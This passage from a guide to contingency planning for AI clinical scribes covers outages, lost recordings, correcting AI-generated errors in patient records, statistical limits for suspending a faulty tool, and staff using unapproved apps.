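The contract should also define "available". A tool that lets users log in but takes an hour to produce a draft is no use to a clinic. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a US government guide to outages of electronic record systems, counts unacceptably slow responses as downtime. Most of its advice applies to AI tools, although it wasn't written for them.

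Real outages can last much longer than nine hours. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* describes a failure that lasted several days in a Swedish county of 457,000 people, with no clear timetable for repair. At a large English hospital in 2016, the system that handled blood tests and other laboratory work was down for three weeks. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 staff about it a few months later for *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*.

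The hospital had no agreed crisis plan and at first underestimated how long the outage would last. The laboratory, which normally handled about 2,000 samples a day, went back to paper and could not keep up. Managers then limited requests to urgent cases, prioritised areas such as the emergency department and eventually brought in more staff, which helped a great deal. Surgeons coped relatively well. They had a flow chart showing which operations could go ahead, and they reordered their lists to leave time to obtain blood.

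A low number of incident reports during an outage is weak evidence of safety, because staff who are struggling to keep a service going may not have time to file them. The hospital concluded from its own review of staff-reported incidents that the outage had harmed nobody, but a consultant pathologist told the researchers about a patient who had received unnecessary treatment.

A service that relies on AI summaries can prepare in the same way by deciding which documents come first. Discharge letters with changed medicines and notes about people at risk of abuse are urgent, while routine letters to patients can usually wait.

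Staff should switch to the fallback after a fixed time, whether or not anyone knows what is wrong. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes an eight-hour outage in a London intensive care unit. The unit had its own plan and moved to paper, using copies of patients' charts that staff could still open offline. But the network failed only in places and the hospital had no general plan, so it took longer to find out whether the fault was in the network or the main server. A clinic that waits to find the fault before switching may have a dozen unwritten notes by then.

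If only the scribe is down, staff can type into the record as usual. If the record system is down too, they need paper forms. ONC recommends that each area keep enough for at least eight hours. It also recommends a written policy on when to declare an outage, who is in charge and how to tell staff without using the failed system. Staff should have a printed copy, since a policy stored on the server may be unavailable during an outage.

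A good template has fields for the facts that could do the most harm if left out. For a clinic, these are the patient's identity, the diagnosis, allergies, changed medicines, outstanding tests and follow-up. A social-care template should also have space for who said what and the person's exact words about any risk.

A second scribe is a useful backup only if it doesn't depend on the same company as the first. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found disruptions to nearly 1,100 services at 759 US hospitals. Two scribes with different names may use the same language model or cloud provider, so a buyer should ask about both. In a failure on this scale, neighbouring hospitals can't lend staff because they have the same problem.

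### Lost recordings, late drafts and fading skills

The worst time for a scribe to fail is just after a conversation, when the audio is lost and the clinician has no notes because they were relying on the tool. They may also remember less than usual. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, suggests this could happen because people retain information better when they produce it themselves, but it gives no measurement of the effect in clinics.

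Clinicians who write down the key facts before opening the draft already have a partial backup. If the recording is lost, they should write the note at once, because one written from memory the next day is much less reliable. They should state in the note that it is from memory, and phone the patient to confirm any detail that could cause serious harm if wrong.

Notes can be lost, duplicated or overwritten when a system comes back after an outage. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology* considers workarounds during downtime a severe hazard, because staff lose the usual electronic checks while copying more information by hand. Somebody should keep a list of everyone seen during the outage and tick off each name once the note is in the right record. ONC also says that data in transit between systems can disappear without warning if staff stop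 or restart the connection incorrectly. A scribe's draft could also arrive hours late and duplicate or overwrite the note the clinician wrote by hand. The system should hold late drafts until the clinician has compared them with the handwritten note.

ONC recommends an unannounced drill at least once a year. CRICO's *EHR Downtime*, advice from the risk-management body for Harvard's medical institutions, says every clinician should take part and drills should cover different times and places. A weekday morning drill doesn't test the night shift, which may have fewer staff and no manager on site.

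Drills also show whether people can still do the work. In the English laboratory outage, consultants were largely untroubled by the lack of routine blood tests, and some spoke of returning to "old fashioned clinical skills". Junior doctors struggled more because they couldn't compare a result with the patient's earlier ones, and they thought some patients had received treatment they didn't need. Consultants coped better partly because they had the authority to decide that a test was unnecessary, but they had also trained when doctors ordered fewer tests.

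Doctors and social workers who have always used a scribe could be in a similar position when they have to write a full note themselves. One remedy is for each of them to work without the tool for one session a month. This takes some time, but it keeps them in practice and gives the service a realistic figure for how long notes take to write without the tool.

### When an error is already on file

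Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes how an error got past a person who had noticed it. A London man in his mid-twenties, who had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, was invited to diabetic screening. The AI summary instead described chest pain, breathlessness and probable angina, said he had type 2 diabetes, and listed medicines with their doses. According to an NHS representative, a member of staff spotted the mistake and began correcting it, but was distracted and saved the original version.

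The man later received the screening invitation, which Nolan presumes the false summary caused. The man assumed the invitation was an administrative mistake. He happened to have a blood test booked for the next day, and the nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through the notes with him.

The review caught the error, but the correction was lost in saving. Any check that ends with a person editing text can fail this way, so the reviewer should reopen the entry after saving. Better still, the software could block a draft from being filed until someone has resolved each disputed field.

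Patients often have to catch errors that the checks missed. In Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), several patients described errors that the professional had not seen. One, who worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. Staff "eventually corrected" it and called it a typo. Another, who has a communication disability, read notes on the NHS App that did not match what they had meant to say.

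The watchdog received 44 stories about scribes, not all of them about errors. They came from people who chose to respond, so they can't show how often patients find mistakes. They also leave out errors that nobody noticed. In a separate poll by Healthwatch England, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people who had had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of them probably had no scribe, but those who did had no particular reason to check their notes for its mistakes.

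An older poll shows what happens after people find a mistake. Healthwatch England's *The extent and impact of inaccurate NHS patient records* (2025) surveyed 1,800 adults about all their records, most of which people will have written. It found that 23% had noticed an error or a gap. Among these people:

| Experience | Share |
|---|---|
| A diagnosed condition was missing | 29% |
| Details of their medication were wrong | 16% |
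| The record listed a condition they didn't have | 9% |
| They struggled to convince staff of something missing from the record | 20% |
| They missed an important test or treatment | 13% |
| They received the wrong medication | 10% |

The 13% who missed a test or treatment amount to about 3% of all adults. Some of the gaps may not be real, because the NHS App usually shows only a summary of the GP record from November 2023 onwards. Nobody knows how many errors were later corrected, but patients told the watchdog that getting them corrected could be a long or difficult process. One person in care showed staff hospital letters that contradicted the GP record, but the staff still relied on the record.

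17% of people over 65 had noticed an error, compared with 33% of those aged 18 to 24. Healthwatch England can't say whether younger people's records are worse or younger people are more likely to check them. If younger people are more likely to check, a service that waits for complaints will miss many errors in older people's records.

### Correcting the record and its consequences

The first job is to warn anyone who might soon act on the error. For a wrong dose or a missing allergy, that means phoning the pharmacy, the ward or the GP the same day, before starting the paperwork.

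NHS England's *Amending patient and service user records* tells staff to keep the original entry readable when they correct a record and to explain the change, because other professionals may already have relied on that entry. Staff should correct a mistake as soon as they can. If a patient asks for a change and the organisation agrees, it must make the change within one month. In the London case, the false diabetes entry would stay legible, with a note that it was wrong and that nobody should rely on it.

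Staff should remove the clinical code for diabetes as well as correct the text, because the computer will keep putting the man on screening lists while the code stays in his record. They should also trace letters, referrals, insurance reports and any later AI summaries that repeated the error, and ask each recipient to correct their copy. In a shared record, the organisation whose employee wrote the entry usually makes the change.

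They then need to check what people did because of the error. A GP may have started a drug, a hospital may have cancelled a scan, or a council may have refused help with meals. Someone should make each decision again using the correct facts. The person affected should hear what was wrong, who saw it, what has changed and whom to contact if the error comes back.

When a patient challenges an entry, NHS England tells the organisation to ask the professional who made it. If that person says the entry is correct, the organisation would not normally change it, though the patient can add a note of disagreement. This rule protects honest clinical opinions, including early diagnoses that later tests ruled out. It works less well for a sentence that a model wrote and a busy doctor approved, because the doctor may remember nothing except what the note says, and the recording may be gone. The doctor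 should then look for other evidence, such as a blood test for diabetes, and mark the entry as disputed and AI-drafted until the dispute is settled.

Once someone has asked for a copy of their whole record, altering or deleting any of it is a criminal offence. A patient who suspects an error may well ask for the whole record, as the London patient did. Staff should answer the request quickly, warn colleagues about the suspected error by means other than the record in the meantime, and ask their information governance team for advice before changing or deleting the entry.

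Finally, the service should report the error. NHS England directs safety concerns to the local incident system, which feeds the national Learn from Patient Safety Events database. Concerns about a medical device also go to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. Many scribes no longer count as devices, so the local report matters more for them. That report should include the draft, the signed version, the recording if it still exists, and the product's version number. Errors that a reviewer caught in time are also worth reporting, because the next reviewer may miss similar ones.

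### When the whole tool is in doubt

Several similar reports, or a bad result in the regular sample of notes, may mean the tool itself is faulty. The service should then apply the limits it set in advance, even if its managers have come to depend on the time the tool saves.

Suppose a service has accepted a critical-error rate of 2% and checks 100 random notes a month. Even if nothing has changed, some months will look bad by chance. Two limits deal with this better than one:

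| Critical errors found in 100 notes | Chance if the true rate is still 2% | Chance if it has risen to 6% | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 5% | 72% | Check every note against its source, and sample again within a week |
| 8 or more | 0.1% | 25% | Stop using the tool |

With monthly samples, the lower limit has a 46% chance of giving at least one false warning a year, so a warning is a good reason to check more closely but not to stop using the tool. The upper limit almost never stops a sound tool, but in most months it would miss a tripling of the error rate, so the second sample matters.

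Some events should stop the tool whatever the error count. These include the software filing a note in the wrong person's record, an error that kills or seriously injures someone, and a run of identical mistakes just after an update. The Clinical Safety Officer should be able to stop the tool without asking whoever is responsible for the savings, and needs a deputy for nights and holidays.

A service may need to turn off only part of a tool. If the fault affects only medicines in discharge letters, for example, the hospital can turn off that section and leave the rest on. If an update caused the fault, going back to the earlier version may be quickest, but only if the supplier has kept that version and can show which version is running. A service that can't get a version number, as happened with the three audited scribes, should plan to go back to manual work.

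The notes already on file need checking too. If the update arrived three weeks before anyone noticed the fault, a service that writes 200 notes each working day has about 3,000 affected notes. That is too many to reread in full, so it is more practical to search them for the known fault, starting with notes about high-risk medicines and notes about people who can't easily correct their own records.

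Before restarting, the service should insist on these conditions:

- The supplier has explained the cause and what it changed.
- The tool handles the recordings that went wrong, as well as the service's usual test set.
- Staff have corrected the affected notes, or have a dated plan to do so.
- The Clinical Safety Officer has updated the hazard log and approved the restart in writing.

A single successful rerun is weak evidence that a fault is fixed, because a language model can produce different text each time. If a fault appears in 30% of runs, there is a 70% chance that one run will look fine, but only about a 3% chance that all ten of ten runs will (0.7¹⁰). After the restart, one team should use the tool for a couple of weeks, with every note checked against its source, before everyone else gets it back.

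### How fallbacks fail

The most common weakness is likely to be a lack of time. A GP who sees 25 patients a day and spends six minutes writing each note needs two and a half hours for notes. If the practice has used the time saved by the scribe to book more appointments, that time is no longer available. The GP will write shorter notes, finish them late at night or leave some until the next day. So the plan has to state which appointments the practice will cancel or move, and who can decide this without calling a meeting. The English hospital coped with its laboratory outage partly by postponing operations.

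The same pressure affects small failures. A reviewer with two minutes per note who gets a flag can either spend ten minutes with the recording or dismiss the flag. If dismissing it takes one click, many will. Managers should check how often staff use the fallback. If a detector raises 40 flags a month and nobody ever marks a field "not stated" or rewrites a section, either the flags are all wrong or nobody is acting on them.

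Staff may also turn to tools that the service hasn't approved, which was happening even without an outage. In 2025 NHS England warned that unapproved scribes could put patients at risk, and the then health secretary, Wes Streeting, said he had heard "down the pub" that some clinicians were using scribes before their employers had caught up, as Nolan reported. Streeting's remark is only an anecdote, but a doctor with 12 unwritten notes and a free app on their phone has a strong reason to use the app when the approved tool is down. If they do, the service has notes from a tool it has never tested, and confidential conversations are on a server it knows nothing about.

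A ban alone probably won't prevent this, so the approved fallback has to be nearly as convenient as the app. Plain dictation software, which types what the clinician says without summarising it, is a good candidate because the NHS has used it for years and the clinician still decides what goes into the note. After each outage, managers should ask staff what they used and make clear that they won't punish honest answers. If someone used an unapproved app, the service can check the resulting notes and ask the app's supplier to delete the recordings.
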